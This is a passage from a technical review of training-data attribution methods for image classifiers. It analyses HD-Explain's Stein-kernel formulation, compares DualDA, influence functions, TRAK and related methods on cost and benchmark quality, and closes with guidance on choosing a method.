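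The newer work has done little to fill that gap. Yolcu and colleagues argue that sparse attributions take less effort to understand, but their experiments measured the distribution of the scores, not how well people understood them. Schoenegger and Roth leave user studies to future work. Kowal and colleagues cite several evaluations in which maps of important pixels or words showed people where a model had detected something but not what it had detected. Maps on training images could have the same limitation.

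Finer explanations also give people more to look at. XDA adds two maps to each training image, so a list of five images becomes 15 pictures, or 30 if the user also wants to see the evidence against the prediction. For someone who only wants to know whether the classifier reacted to the frog or the leaf, one training image with its two maps may be more useful than five images without maps, but no study here has compared the two.

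## Comparing input gradients with a Stein kernel

At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Sarvmaili and colleagues presented HD-Explain (Highly-precise and Data-centric Explanation), a method intended to avoid both the computation that parameter gradients require and the repetitive explanations of older methods. It uses derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. For a CIFAR-10 image, this input gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, whereas the parameter gradient of ResNet-18 has 11 million. HD-Explain compares two images using a formula that researchers developed to test whether data fit a probability model.

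### Stein's identity

Suppose a model gives every number x a probability density p(x). The Stein score, s(x), is the derivative of log p(x). For the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, s(x) is −x. Multiplying p(x) by a constant doesn't change the score, so a user can compute it without knowing the constant that makes the total probability equal one, which is often very hard to find for a complex model.

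According to Stein's identity, if the data come from the model, the average of

s(x)f(x) + f′(x)

is zero for every smooth function f whose product with p vanishes at the edges of the range. With f(x) = x and the standard normal distribution, the expression is 1 − x², which averages zero because x² averages 1. If the data instead come from a normal distribution with mean 1, x² averages 2 and the expression averages −1, which reveals the misfit.

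A single function can miss a misfit. For example, f(x) = x can't distinguish the standard normal distribution from data that only take the values 1 and −1. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation*, therefore look for the largest violation within a whole family of functions. They define the family through a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two points are. The square of the largest violation is then the average, over pairs of data points, of

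κ(x, x′) = k s(x)·s(x′) + s(x)·∇′k + s(x′)·∇k + trace(∇∇′k)

Here ∇ and ∇′ are the gradients with respect to x and x′, and the trace sums the terms in which both derivatives refer to the same coordinate. This average is the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which under mild conditions is zero only if the data come from the model.

HD-Explain's default is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k = exp(−γr²), where r is the distance between the two points and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In d dimensions, the trace is (2γd − 4γ²r²)k, and the four terms add up to

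κ = k × [s·s′ + 2γ(x − x′)·(s − s′) + 2γd − 4γ²r²]

The paper's discussion of the trace term gives only its first part, 2γdk, and omits the rest. The omission matters in one dimension. For the standard normal distribution with γ = ½, κ is −1.08 for the points 1 and −1, but the shorter formula gives −0.54. The missing part hardly matters in the running example, which has 3,082 dimensions. Even when two images are so far apart that γr² is 5 and k is below 0.007, the missing part is only 0.3% of the first part.

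In the same example, pairing 1 or −1 with itself gives a κ of 2. Data split equally between 1 and −1 therefore have a discrepancy of (2 − 1.08)/2 = 0.46, so the kernel detects a misfit that f(x) = x does not. Data that are always 1 fit even worse, with a discrepancy of 2.

### From misfit to support

HD-Explain uses κ itself as the attribution score. Each point is an image together with its label, written as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a test input, the label is the predicted class. The training images with the highest κ form the explanation.

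Sarvmaili and colleagues justify this by arguing that a well-trained classifier should have a low discrepancy from its own training data, and that κ therefore captures a relationship between the model and those data. In their example of 500 points in two crescent-shaped classes, rotating the points or changing the ratio between the classes raised the discrepancy.

But this argument concerns the average of κ over all pairs, so it gives no reason to think that one example supports another when κ is high for that pair. A high κ raises the discrepancy, as it did for the data that were always 1. HD-Explain therefore has to be justified by what the terms of κ measure.

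Sarvmaili and colleagues read the trace term as the similarity of the raw images and the term with s·s′ as their similarity in the context of the trained model. They conjecture that the remaining two terms reflect how a prediction would change if a training example were closer to the test input. This conjecture can't hold for every kernel, because with the linear kernel, k = x·x′, the two terms are s(x)·x and s(x′)·x′, and each depends on only one of the examples.

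### Two relaxations

A classifier gives P(y|x), the probability of a label for a given image, but the formula uses the joint probability of image and label. The logarithm of that joint probability is log P(x) + log P(y|x). Sarvmaili and colleagues treat every image in the dataset as equally likely and set the derivative of log P(x) to zero. The Stein score then has 3,072 entries for the pixels and ten for the label.

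A uniform distribution over 50,000 separate images is not a smooth density, so it has no derivative. A uniform distribution over all possible pixel values does have a derivative of zero, but it makes random noise as likely as a photograph. Its density also doesn't vanish at the edges of the range, so Stein's identity can fail. For example, if x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, s(x) is zero, and with f(x) = x the expression averages 1 instead of 0. Sarvmaili and colleagues defend the relaxation by arguing that every input to be explained is a real image, and they think it is probably valid only for explaining predictions.

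The other relaxation treats the label y as continuous so that one can differentiate with respect to it. The derivative depends on how one extends the log-probability to values between the actual labels. Let q be the vector of class probabilities. The formulas log(y·q) and y·log q are equal at every actual label, but the derivative of the first is q divided by the probability of the labelled class, and the derivative of the second is log q. Sarvmaili and colleagues derive log q, but their pseudocode uses q itself.

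The choice can change the ranking. The table shows what the label entries contribute to s·s′ in the earlier three-class case, where the test input has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Training example | Probabilities | Using q | Using log q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned almost perfectly | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.69 | 20.7 |
| Learned less well | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.49 | 7.4 |
| From another class | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.29 | 6.5 |
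| Probably mislabelled | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.22 | 8.1 |

The mislabelled image ranks last with q and second with log q. Taking logarithms also strongly favours any training image on which the network is very confident, because the near-zero probabilities of the other classes have large negative logarithms.

Both relaxations have rigorous replacements, but Sarvmaili and colleagues preferred a faster approximation. *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels* (2020) compares only the conditional distributions, so it doesn't need P(x), and describes its tests as extendable to class labels. In *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, Matteucci and Kalinke (2026) developed a general version that covers discrete outputs. They prove that their discrepancy is zero only if the model gives the right conditional distribution for almost all inputs.

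A rigorous HD-Explain might look much like the older methods. Matteucci and Kalinke's kernel needs a function of the input and label that averages zero exactly when the model's probabilities are right. For a classifier, the label minus the probabilities meets this condition. With a simple similarity function K for the inputs, the score for two examples is then

(r · r′) K(x, x′)

where r and r′ are again the residuals. This has the same form as the dot product of two last-layer gradients. The input gradients have disappeared, and training images with large residuals would again have an advantage.

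### Confident predictions

HD-Explain depends much less on the network when the network is confident. By the chain rule, the input gradient of a label's log-probability is the negated residual multiplied by the derivatives of the raw class scores. If the network gives the label a probability close to 1, the residual is close to zero and the input gradient usually is too.

Suppose this is true of both the test input and the training images, the score uses q, and γ is 1/d. The score is then about 3k for a training image of the predicted class and 2k for any other. Frogs therefore rank by their pixel distance from the test input, and an image of another class can outrank a frog only if its k is more than 1.5 times the frog's. This is close to a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels within the predicted class.

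Sarvmaili and colleagues similarly found that the highest-ranked images shared the test input's colour palette, background colour and object position. When they lowered the threshold to include weaker matches, HD-Explain also returned uninformative images, which they attribute to its reliance on RBF similarity. They add that explanation quality depends on how well the network generalises. For example, when a prediction is correct but has low confidence, the method may select images of other classes.

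### Storage and query time

HD-Explain caches 3,082 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, 3,072 for the input gradient and 10 for the class outputs. At four bytes per number, the cache for the whole training set takes up about 616 megabytes. The kernel also needs the images, which add 154 megabytes at one byte per colour value.

Computing input gradients is simpler than computing per-example parameter gradients. In a trained network, the loss on one image doesn't depend on the pixels of another, so one backward pass through a batch gives a separate input gradient for every image. The same pass gives only the sum of the parameter gradients over the batch.

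The size of the cache doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which Sarvmaili and colleagues present as a major advantage for large networks, but it grows with the size of the images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images of that size, the cache takes up about 776 gigabytes.

| Cache | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
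|---|---|---|
| Full parameter gradients | 2.2 TB | 131 TB |
| Input gradients and class outputs (HD-Explain) | 0.62 GB | 776 GB |
| Projected parameter gradients, one network | 0.8 GB | 77 GB |
| Latent vectors and class outputs | 0.10 GB | 16 GB |

The projected gradients in the table have 4,096 numbers per image for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. HD-Explain needs far less space than full parameter gradients, but on ImageNet it needs ten times as much as projected gradients and almost 50 times as much as latent representations. At 5 gigabytes per second, a drive would take more than two and a half minutes to read HD-Explain's ImageNet cache.

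For each query in the running case, HD-Explain computes one input gradient and evaluates κ 50,000 times. Each evaluation takes about four dot products between vectors of 3,082 entries, so all 50,000 take about 616 million multiplications. That is slightly more than the network needs to classify one image and about 24 times as many as a nearest-neighbour search on latent representations needs.

### The experiments

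Sarvmaili and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), 20,000 microscope images of ovarian cancer tissue, and 7,023 brain scans. They compared HD-Explain with influence functions, representer points, and a version of TracIn that uses only the last checkpoint. They also tested HD-Explain*, a variant that replaces the pixels with the latent representation and the network with its last layer.

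HD-Explain's examples looked more like the test inputs. It returned other brown frogs for a brown frog, more deer on grass for a deer on grass, and scans with the same orientation for brain scans. When the network mistook a bird for a cat, one of HD-Explain's examples was a deer. Representer points returned the same images for two different house-number photographs. Medical experts did not evaluate the explanations of the scans and tissue images, and Sarvmaili and colleagues leave the medical interpretation to specialists.

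The main experiment tested whether explanations of altered copies of training images included the originals. With faint noise, the hit rate was above 80% for HD-Explain and HD-Explain* but at most 10% for the other methods. Coverage, which measures how varied the explanations are across test inputs, was between 10% and 50% for the older methods and substantially higher for HD-Explain. Over all 300,000 copies, coverage on CIFAR-10 couldn't exceed 5.6%, so these figures must come from smaller groups of test inputs. Calculating the coverage of a random choice would require knowing the size of those groups.

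When Sarvmaili and colleagues flipped the images horizontally instead of adding noise, HD-Explain's hit rate fell, while HD-Explain* and the older methods were less affected. The researchers assume that flipping never changes an image's meaning, which is doubtful for house numbers, since a mirrored 2 looks rather like a 5.

Representer points were the fastest method, and HD-Explain* came second. HD-Explain was faster than influence functions on every dataset and faster than TracIn on CIFAR-10, although it used the whole network and the other two used only the last layer. Sarvmaili and colleagues judged that the older methods can't explain the whole network on an A100, but they didn't time them on one. They ran everything on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card.

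### Choosing the kernel

In a separate comparison, the inverse multiquadric (IMQ) kernel had a higher hit rate and coverage than the RBF kernel, with the largest advantage for flipped images. The IMQ kernel probably did better because it falls more slowly with distance. In one common form, k = 1/√(1 + γr²), it is still 0.30 when γr² is 10, whereas the RBF kernel is only 0.00005. A flipped image can be far from its original in pixel space, but with the IMQ kernel, the original can still make the list because of its input gradient and class outputs.

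The linear kernel was much faster than the other two but gave worse explanations, though they were still better than those from the older methods. Because the choice of kernel affects the results, Sarvmaili and colleagues advise users to test several kernels on their own data before relying on HD-Explain.

### Finding wrong labels

Sarvmaili and colleagues also tested whether HD-Explain can find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and sorted the training set by each image's score for itself, repeating the experiment 30 times. HD-Explain found few of the wrong labels, but HD-Explain* did better than representer points and influence functions.

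The formula may explain this. For an image paired with itself, r is zero and k is 1, so the RBF score is the squared length of the Stein score plus a constant. In the last-layer variant, the latent part of the Stein score is −Wᵀ times the residual, so a mislabelled image usually gets a high score. With pixels, the length also depends on how sensitive the whole network is to each image, which may hide the effect of the residual. Sarvmaili and colleagues describe label debugging as a side benefit and don't claim it is practical for real applications.

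### How strong the evidence is

The large gap in hit rate is good evidence that HD-Explain is not class-level, but much weaker evidence that the explanation reflects what the network does. A search on raw pixels would also pass the test with noisy copies, and the RBF kernel likewise gives higher scores to images whose pixels are closer. The drop in hit rate on flipped images supports this interpretation. Sarvmaili and colleagues also trained their networks on flipped and noisy images, so the altered copies resembled the training data.

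HD-Explain* can't benefit from pixel similarity in the same way, so its high hit rate is more interesting. But it may not require the Stein kernel. The dot product of the latent parts of two Stein scores is r·(WWᵀ)r′, which compares residuals much as last-layer gradients do. An important difference is that the RBF kernel uses the distance between latent representations instead of their dot product, so a long latent vector gives a training image no advantage. The constant 2γd also keeps close neighbours near the top of the ranking when the residuals are almost zero.

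A nearest-neighbour search on latent representations uses the same distance and would probably find the noisy copies too. Sarvmaili and colleagues didn't compare HD-Explain* with this search or with gradient cosine, so their results don't show whether it is better than these simpler methods.

The baselines could also have been stronger. All three used only the last layer. Influence functions and TracIn returned nearly identical examples, which Sarvmaili and colleagues attribute to their shared reliance on changes in the parameters. Heavy damping could also produce this similarity, because it makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix. The last-layer Hessian of ResNet-18 is small enough for an exact calculation. The run times also depend on the implementation. Storing each last-layer gradient as a residual and a latent vector, instead of using automatic differentiation,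 would make TracIn's comparisons much faster.

None of the experiments tests whether training on the listed images caused the prediction. Sarvmaili and colleagues didn't compare their method with TRAK because, in their view, such methods describe a family of models with the same architecture, and training several models or adding further approximations makes the scores unfaithful to the one network that the user wants explained. This is a fair objection to averaged scores, but a causal test is still needed. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for users who have only the finished model. The test involves training that model further and measuring how sensitive it is to individual training examples. Since HD-Explain also needs only the finished network, the test would suit it well.

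One could instead defend HD-Explain as a similarity method that makes no causal claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this position for its lists of similar training texts, requiring only that the similarity reflect the model's own representation and not an outside measure. Pixel distance is an outside measure, so HD-Explain meets this condition only in part. HD-Explain* comes closer because it compares latent representations, and Sarvmaili and colleagues recommend it to users who worry about the influence of raw pixels.

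Randomising the network's parameters would be a quick way to test how much of HD-Explain's ranking comes from the pixels. Sarvmaili and colleagues didn't report such a test, and no independent group appears to have published one since. Matteucci and Kalinke list HD-Explain among the successful applications of conditional Stein methods, but their experiments test how well models fit data, not how well HD-Explain explains predictions.

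## Cost and quality measured on classification benchmarks

Sarvmaili and colleagues compared HD-Explain with three older methods. In a 2025 study, Yolcu and colleagues compared nine methods on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and AwA2 (photographs of 50 kinds of animal). The nine were their own DualDA, representer points, TRAK, TracIn, gradient dot products, gradient cosine, and influence functions with three different solvers (LiSSA, Arnoldi iteration, and EK-FAC).

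Yolcu and colleagues used seven tests. Five were the identical class, identical subclass, wrong-label and shortcut tests and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The other two retrain the network on part of the training data, chosen by attribution score. They conclude that DualDA is far faster than the other methods and at least competitive in quality. But DualDA is their own method, and they chose the settings for the other methods, which affected both the speed-ups and the quality scores.

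### What the speed-ups count

Yolcu et al. report that DualDA explains a prediction up to 4.1 million times as fast as the original form of influence functions, and up to 11,000 times as fast as their most efficient approximation. The 11,000-fold speed-up was measured on CIFAR-10 and counts only query time. It falls to 383-fold when preparation is included. The speed-up over the same approximation was 4,000-fold without preparation and 175-fold with it on MNIST, and 8,000-fold without preparation and 520-fold with it on AwA2.

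The total speed-up depends on how many predictions the user explains, because preparation happens only once. The table shows this effect for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using timings from the 2024 version of the study. The influence functions used LiSSA on the last layer only, and the projected gradients had 128 numbers per image.

| Method | Preparation (s) | Each query (s) | 1 query | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | Extra memory (MB) |
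|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | none | 785 | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 91 days | none reported |
| Projected gradients | 1,067 | 0.016 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes | 5,480 |
| Representer points | 65 | 0.003 | 65 seconds | 66 seconds | 97 seconds | 21 |
| DualDA | 42 | 0.003 | 42 seconds | 42 seconds | 72 seconds | 21 |

DualDA was about 260,000 times as fast as influence functions per query. With preparation time included, it was 19 times as fast for a single prediction, about 1,850 times as fast for 100 predictions, and about 109,000 times as fast for 10,000.

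The break-even point between two methods is the extra preparation time of one divided by the time it saves on each query. For projected gradients and influence functions, this is 1,067/785, or about 1.4 queries, so projected gradients take less total time from the second query on. Representer points and DualDA take less total time than influence functions from the first query.

Preparation must be repeated whenever the network changes. A team that retrains its classifier every night and explains ten predictions a day would spend about 2.2 hours a day on influence functions, 18 minutes on projected gradients and a minute on representer points.

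### Why the slow methods were so slow

Much of the 785 seconds probably has little to do with influence functions. A query took about the same time, 795 seconds, on MNIST with a much smaller network. Comparing whole-network gradients directly, which needs no inverse Hessian, still took 546 seconds per query on MNIST because the gradients of all the training images weren't cached and had to be recomputed each time.

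A user who only wants last-layer scores can avoid both the recomputation and LiSSA. For a last layer with 5,120 weights, inverting the exact Hessian once takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Each query then needs about 26 million multiplications to apply the inverse. Comparing the result with one training gradient takes about 5,120 more, or about 256 million for all 50,000 images. The total per query is about half of what the network needs to classify one image, so computing exact last-layer influence scores should take a small fraction of a second per query, though none of these studies timed it.

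The 2025 study again restricted LiSSA to the last layer and ran it for as many steps as there were training images. A query on AwA2 took 35 minutes, so explaining 10,000 predictions would take 243 days. EK-FAC and Arnoldi iteration do most of their computation in advance, so the speed-up over the most efficient approximation is much smaller than 4.1 million.

The memory figures also depend on the implementation. The figure for projected gradients on CIFAR-10 is 5,480 megabytes, 260 times that for DualDA, but nearly all of it is the random matrix, which has 128 rows of 11 million numbers. The projected gradients themselves take up about 25 megabytes. Park and colleagues' program generates the random signs as needed instead of storing them, which would make the two methods' memory use almost equal.

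### Wrong labels against subclasses

The 2024 study scored influence functions, projected gradients, representer points and DualDA on four tests. Most of the scores come from 4,000 test images. Random choice would score 0.10 on the class and subclass tests, 0.50 on the wrong-label test and 0.03 on the shortcut test.

| Dataset and method | Identical class | Identical subclass | Wrong labels | Shortcuts |
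|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence functions | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| MNIST, projected gradients | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.108 | 0.947 |
| MNIST, representer points | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, DualDA | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10, influence functions | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradients | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10, representer points | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
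| CIFAR-10, DualDA | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.430 |

On MNIST, influence functions found nearly all the wrong labels but did no better than chance at picking an image of the right digit. Projected gradients were good at picking the right digit but poor at finding wrong labels. This method uses gradients of a raw class score instead of the loss and divides by the length of the training gradient, so a large residual gave a training image no advantage. Influence functions include the residual, which is large for a mislabelled image and small for a marked image that the network has learned well. That would also explain why influence functions never ranked a marked image first in the shortcut test.

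A score far below 0.5 on wrong labels is still informative, because reversing the order of the images turns a score of s into 1 − s. Projected gradients would get 0.892 on MNIST if the user checked the lowest-scoring images first, but the user would have to know in advance to reverse the order.

DualDA came between the two extremes on MNIST, and Yolcu and colleagues present this consistency as its main strength. On CIFAR-10, however, it scored about the same as influence functions on the subclass test and just over half as much as projected gradients. Someone who wants explanations that reflect more than the class would have done better with projected gradients, though that method needed 18 minutes of preparation.

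The 2025 results show the same conflict between different values of DualDA's setting C. On AwA2, DualDA detected wrong labels almost perfectly with fewer support vectors, while using more raised its subclass score from 0.45 to 0.70. Choosing at random within the correct merged class would score about 0.50 in that version of the test, so DualDA didn't distinguish the subclasses at its lowest score. The support vectors are borderline and misclassified images, which help in finding wrong labels but are poor examples for explaining an ordinary prediction.

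The effect of C on the LDS differed between datasets. More support vectors lowered the score on MNIST but raised it on CIFAR-10 and AwA2. No single value of C was best for every test, even within one dataset.

### Conflicts between results

Some of the 2024 scores are hard to reconcile with the formulas. Representer points fitted to the true labels should always pass the identical class test, because only images of the predicted class can get positive scores. However, they scored 0.614 on CIFAR-10. Their scores on wrong labels, 0.499 and 0.532, are also odd, because Sui and colleagues found that sorting images by their representer weights works well for finding wrong labels.

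The way the surrogate was fitted may explain both results. Yolcu and colleagues used the program by the designers of representer points, who recommend fitting the new last layer to a trained network's probabilities instead of the labels. With that fitting, an image of a truck can get a positive weight for "frog", and a wrong label has little effect on the weights. If so, the low scores apply to surrogates fitted to probabilities and are weak evidence about those fitted to labels.

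The best score on the identical class test for CIFAR-10 was only 0.868, which two methods shared. The same two tied at 0.979 on MNIST. This is probably because the program compared the example's class with the test input's true class instead of its predicted class. A method that always returned an image of the predicted class would then have a score equal to the network's accuracy. If so, 0.868 is a perfect result and doesn't conflict with the near-perfect class scores that Hanawa and colleagues reported for gradient cosine.

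The results for influence functions are harder to reconcile. Hanawa and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, influence functions often returned the same few images regardless of the test input's class. In the 2024 study by Yolcu and colleagues, they came close to the apparent maximum on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the small last layer of their MNIST network caused the failure. The two groups also used different networks and approximations, so neither result is a good guide to how influence functions will behave on another classifier.

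On MNIST, DualDA scored 0.758 on the shortcut test in the 2024 version of the study, but failed the 2025 version's test at all three values of C in the main comparison. The 2024 test measures only whether the highest-scoring image carries the mark. The 2025 test measures whether all the marked images rank above the unmarked ones, which a sparse method can't achieve if it gives most of the marked images a score of zero. The 2024 test is more relevant to a user who sees a list of five images. However, its CIFAR-10 scores come from only 72 test images, because the mark usually had little effect on the network's predictions. Each score has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap of 0.07 between DualDA and projected gradients could easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.17 between DualDA and representer points is less likely to be.

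Scores from the two versions aren't comparable on the other tests either. The 2024 study evaluated only the top example, merged classes at random, and searched for mislabeled images using each image's total score over the test set instead of its self-influence.

### Retraining on the highest- and lowest-scoring images

The two retraining tests use a single ranking of the training images, pooled over all test inputs. In coreset selection, the network is retrained on only the highest-ranked images, and higher accuracy means a better method. Adversarial data pruning removes those images instead, so lower accuracy is better. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on a tenth of the data.

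| Method | Highest-ranked tenth (%) | Lowest-ranked tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DualDA, C = 10⁻⁷ | 24.1 | 29.4 |
| DualDA, C = 10⁻³ | 47.2 | 71.9 |
| DualDA, C = 10⁻¹ | 55.6 | 72.5 |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Influence functions, Arnoldi | 40.4 | 65.8 |
| Influence functions, EK-FAC | 35.8 | 63.3 |
| TracIn | 28.2 | 60.7 |
| Gradient dot product | 39.0 | 61.3 |
| Gradient cosine | 27.5 | 44.5 |
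| TRAK | 38.2 | 65.8 |
| Representer points | 45.9 | 67.9 |

For every method, the images with the lowest scores made a better training set than those with the highest. This can happen because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, a coreset should be sufficient for training on its own, whereas most influence methods identify the images that are most necessary when all the others are present. An unusual image may be necessary for one prediction but nearly useless in a small training set, so coreset selection is a poor test of explanations.

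The table also shows that DualDA's success depends heavily on C. Yolcu and colleagues report that DualDA did best in the pruning test on CIFAR-10, with the lowest accuracy, 29.4%, against 44.5% for the runner-up, gradient cosine. That result used C = 10⁻⁷, a value chosen after seeing the scores. At the three values in the main comparison, its accuracy was between 65.0% and 72.5%, worse than gradient cosine, TracIn, gradient dot products and EK-FAC. At 10⁻⁷, nearly all images of a class have the same weight, so DualDA also loses the sparsity that is supposed to make its explanations easy to read.

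Training on images from one end of the ranking gave 24% accuracy and training on the other end gave 29%, which suggests that both ends contained almost no images of some classes. If some classes have longer latent vectors, their images will rank highest on average, and the network will be trained on few examples of the other classes. The pruning score would then reflect class balance more than the importance of individual images.

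AwA2 shows stronger signs of this. With DualDA at C = 10⁻³, training on the lowest-ranked tenth, two tenths and three tenths of the images gave accuracies of 13.9%, 28.3% and 42.0%. For LiSSA, they were 9.2%, 20.4% and 31.6%, while TRAK's lowest tenth gave 86.0%. Accuracy would climb steadily like this, by 10 to 15 points per tenth, if each additional tenth added a few new kinds of animal, since a network can't recognise an animal it has never seen. DualDA gives many images a score of exactly zero. If the dataset is sorted by class and tied images stay in their original order, the lowest tenth will cover only a few classes. CIFAR-10 isn't sorted by class, and the same setting gave 71.9% there. Breaking ties at random would show whether this explains DualDA's good pruning scores on AwA2.

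Removing only the highest-ranked tenth of the images, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation, gave similar results for all the methods, with CIFAR-10 accuracy between 78.4% and 82.3%. Single runs also varied. With representer points, keeping 80% of the images gave 78.2% accuracy, less than the 80.6% from keeping 70%, so differences of two or three points mean little.

### Weak versions of the older methods

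The settings in the 2025 study made the older methods fast but probably less accurate. TracIn, gradient dot products and gradient cosine used gradients projected to 128 dimensions, which gives a typical error of about 0.09 in a cosine. Among 50,000 training gradients at right angles to the test gradient, the highest estimated cosine would be about 0.38 by chance. With 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.07. These errors could easily push close matches out of the top five.

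TRAK used projections of 2,048 numbers and a single network, although averaging over five networks more than doubled its LDS in Park and colleagues' experiments on cats and dogs. A single network is a fair choice for explaining that network's own predictions, but TRAK scores lowest on the LDS in this setting. Increasing all these projections to 4,096 numbers would raise each cache on CIFAR-10 to only 0.8 gigabytes.

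The CIFAR-10 network, trained on 90% of the training images, was also less accurate than usual, at about 81% compared with about 95% for a well-trained ResNet-18. A weaker network leaves larger residuals on more images. This changes which images influence functions and gradient dot products select, and it gives DualDA more misclassified images to use as support vectors.

Gradient cosine and LiSSA have no scores for finding wrong labels, so an average rank over seven tests compares methods on different sets of tests. The average also weights finding wrong labels and explaining predictions equally, which few users would want.

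### Results from another group

Tailor and colleagues (2026) also tested their own method, the label-free Bayesian criterion, but they had no stake in how the older methods ranked against one another. Their removal test counts how many predictions become wrong after retraining without the selected examples. Besides CIFAR-10, they ran it on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) with a small network, and on RTE, a text task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with the language model BERT.

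The best older method varied by dataset. It was TRAK on CIFAR-10 and influence functions with EK-FAC on the clothing images, where the Bayesian criterion still changed more predictions at every number of removals. On the text task, EK-FAC was the best of all the methods when few examples were removed. A user with a text classifier therefore has little reason to rely on a ranking from CIFAR-10, although the text result comes from only 50 test inputs.

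Tailor and colleagues restrict every method to training examples with the same label as the test input. This is a sensible way to measure how well each method ranks examples within a class, but it doesn't penalize methods that would otherwise return images of the wrong class. Users who don't apply the same filter may get worse results from gradient dot products or influence functions.

Influence functions do less badly in the test with patched images when only the top of the list is considered. EK-FAC placed few of the patched images in the top 50, but its mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first patched image, was 0.504. It would be 0.5 if the first patched image were always in second place. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.217 for gradient dot products, 0.189 for TRAK, 0.045 for random choice, and 1.000 for cosine similarity between latent representations,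 which always ranked a patched image first. A list of five from EK-FAC would often have contained a patched image.

They also tried coreset selection and included a random baseline, which the tables of Yolcu and colleagues lack. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 30.8% accuracy with randomly chosen images, 23.2% with images chosen by influence functions with EK-FAC, and 15.7% with images chosen by TRAK. With the faster variant of the Bayesian criterion, it reached 35.3%. Taking the same number of images from each class greatly improved the older methods, which supports the suspicion that unbalanced classes distorted the retraining results in the other study.

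### How cost grows with the problem

Timings for one network don't show how long a method will take on a larger one. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd compare methods by how their running time grows with the number of training examples n, parameters p and training steps T. Running time grows with n for representer points, np for influence functions, and npT for TracIn if it uses every step. They treat influence functions as a method whose computation can't be shared across queries, but EK-FAC has since made sharing possible because its approximation of the Hessian is reusable.

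Retraining, by contrast, requires an enormous amount of computation at first but only a modest amount for each later query. A user who keeps the 50,001 networks from a leave-one-out experiment, which would fill 2.2 terabytes in the running case, can analyse any new test input with 50,001 forward passes. Feldman and Zhang's method of training on random subsets needs far fewer networks. If its 4,000 networks were ResNet-18s, they would fill 176 gigabytes, and each query would require about 2.2 × 10¹² multiplications, which a fast graphics processor could do in less than a second once the networks are in memory. A laboratory that has already trained such a collection may get better removal effects from it than from any estimate, although these effects describe the training procedure rather than one particular network.

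Calculating removal effects for a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the network takes much less computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Jia and colleagues that does this with latent features from an already trained network, in time proportional to n log n for n training examples. The scores are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but Jia and colleagues found that they ranked examples similarly to real leave-one-out retraining on several kinds of data.

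### Choosing a method

The choice of method should start with the user's question, because methods that answer one question well often fail on another. The table lists a starting point for each question.

| Question | A few test inputs | Thousands of test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which training images does the network treat as similar? | Latent cosine within the predicted class | The same |
| Which images are similar in ways that the last layer may have lost? | Gradient cosine over all layers | The same, with projected gradients |
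| Which images would change the prediction if removed? | MAGIC if the training run is short, smooth and reproducible, otherwise EK-FAC | EK-FAC, or TRAK averaged over several networks |
| Which images have wrong labels? | Loss or gradient length, with no test input needed | The same |
| Did a suspected mark or background cause the prediction? | Latent cosine, then retraining without the images found | The same |
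| Which images add up to the class score? | DualDA or representer points, after checking the surrogate against the network | The same |

The scores only suggest what effect removing images would have. A user who intends to act on them, for example by deleting data, should first retrain several times without the listed images and compare the results with those from removing random images.

The choice of method also depends on how many queries the user expects before the next retraining. To find the break-even number of queries, the user can time each method's preparation and ten queries on the actual network, then divide the extra preparation time by the time saved per query. Published timings are a poor substitute for these measurements, as the 785 seconds for a last-layer calculation show.

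Memory limits how many numbers the user can store for each training image. At four bytes per number, the limit is the available memory in bytes divided by four times the number of training images. With 8 gigabytes and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the user can store 40,000 numbers per image. That is more than enough for latent representations or a projection to 4,096 numbers, and just enough for TRAK with 20,000 numbers from each of two networks.

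For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the same 8 gigabytes hold only about 1,560 numbers per image at four bytes each. The 2,048 latent numbers of a ResNet-50 don't fit at that size, but at two bytes each they take up 5.2 gigabytes. Gradients would have to be compressed to far fewer than the 15,000 numbers that Park and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues make the compression fast with GraSS, but a smaller projection can still lower the quality of the scores. A user who knows all the test inputs in advance doesn't need a cache.

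Finally, the user should compare the chosen method with a latent cosine search on the same hundred or so test inputs, using a test that matches the question. The latent search needs only one forward pass over the training set and found the patched images as well as far more elaborate methods did, so a slower method is worth using only if it does better on this test.
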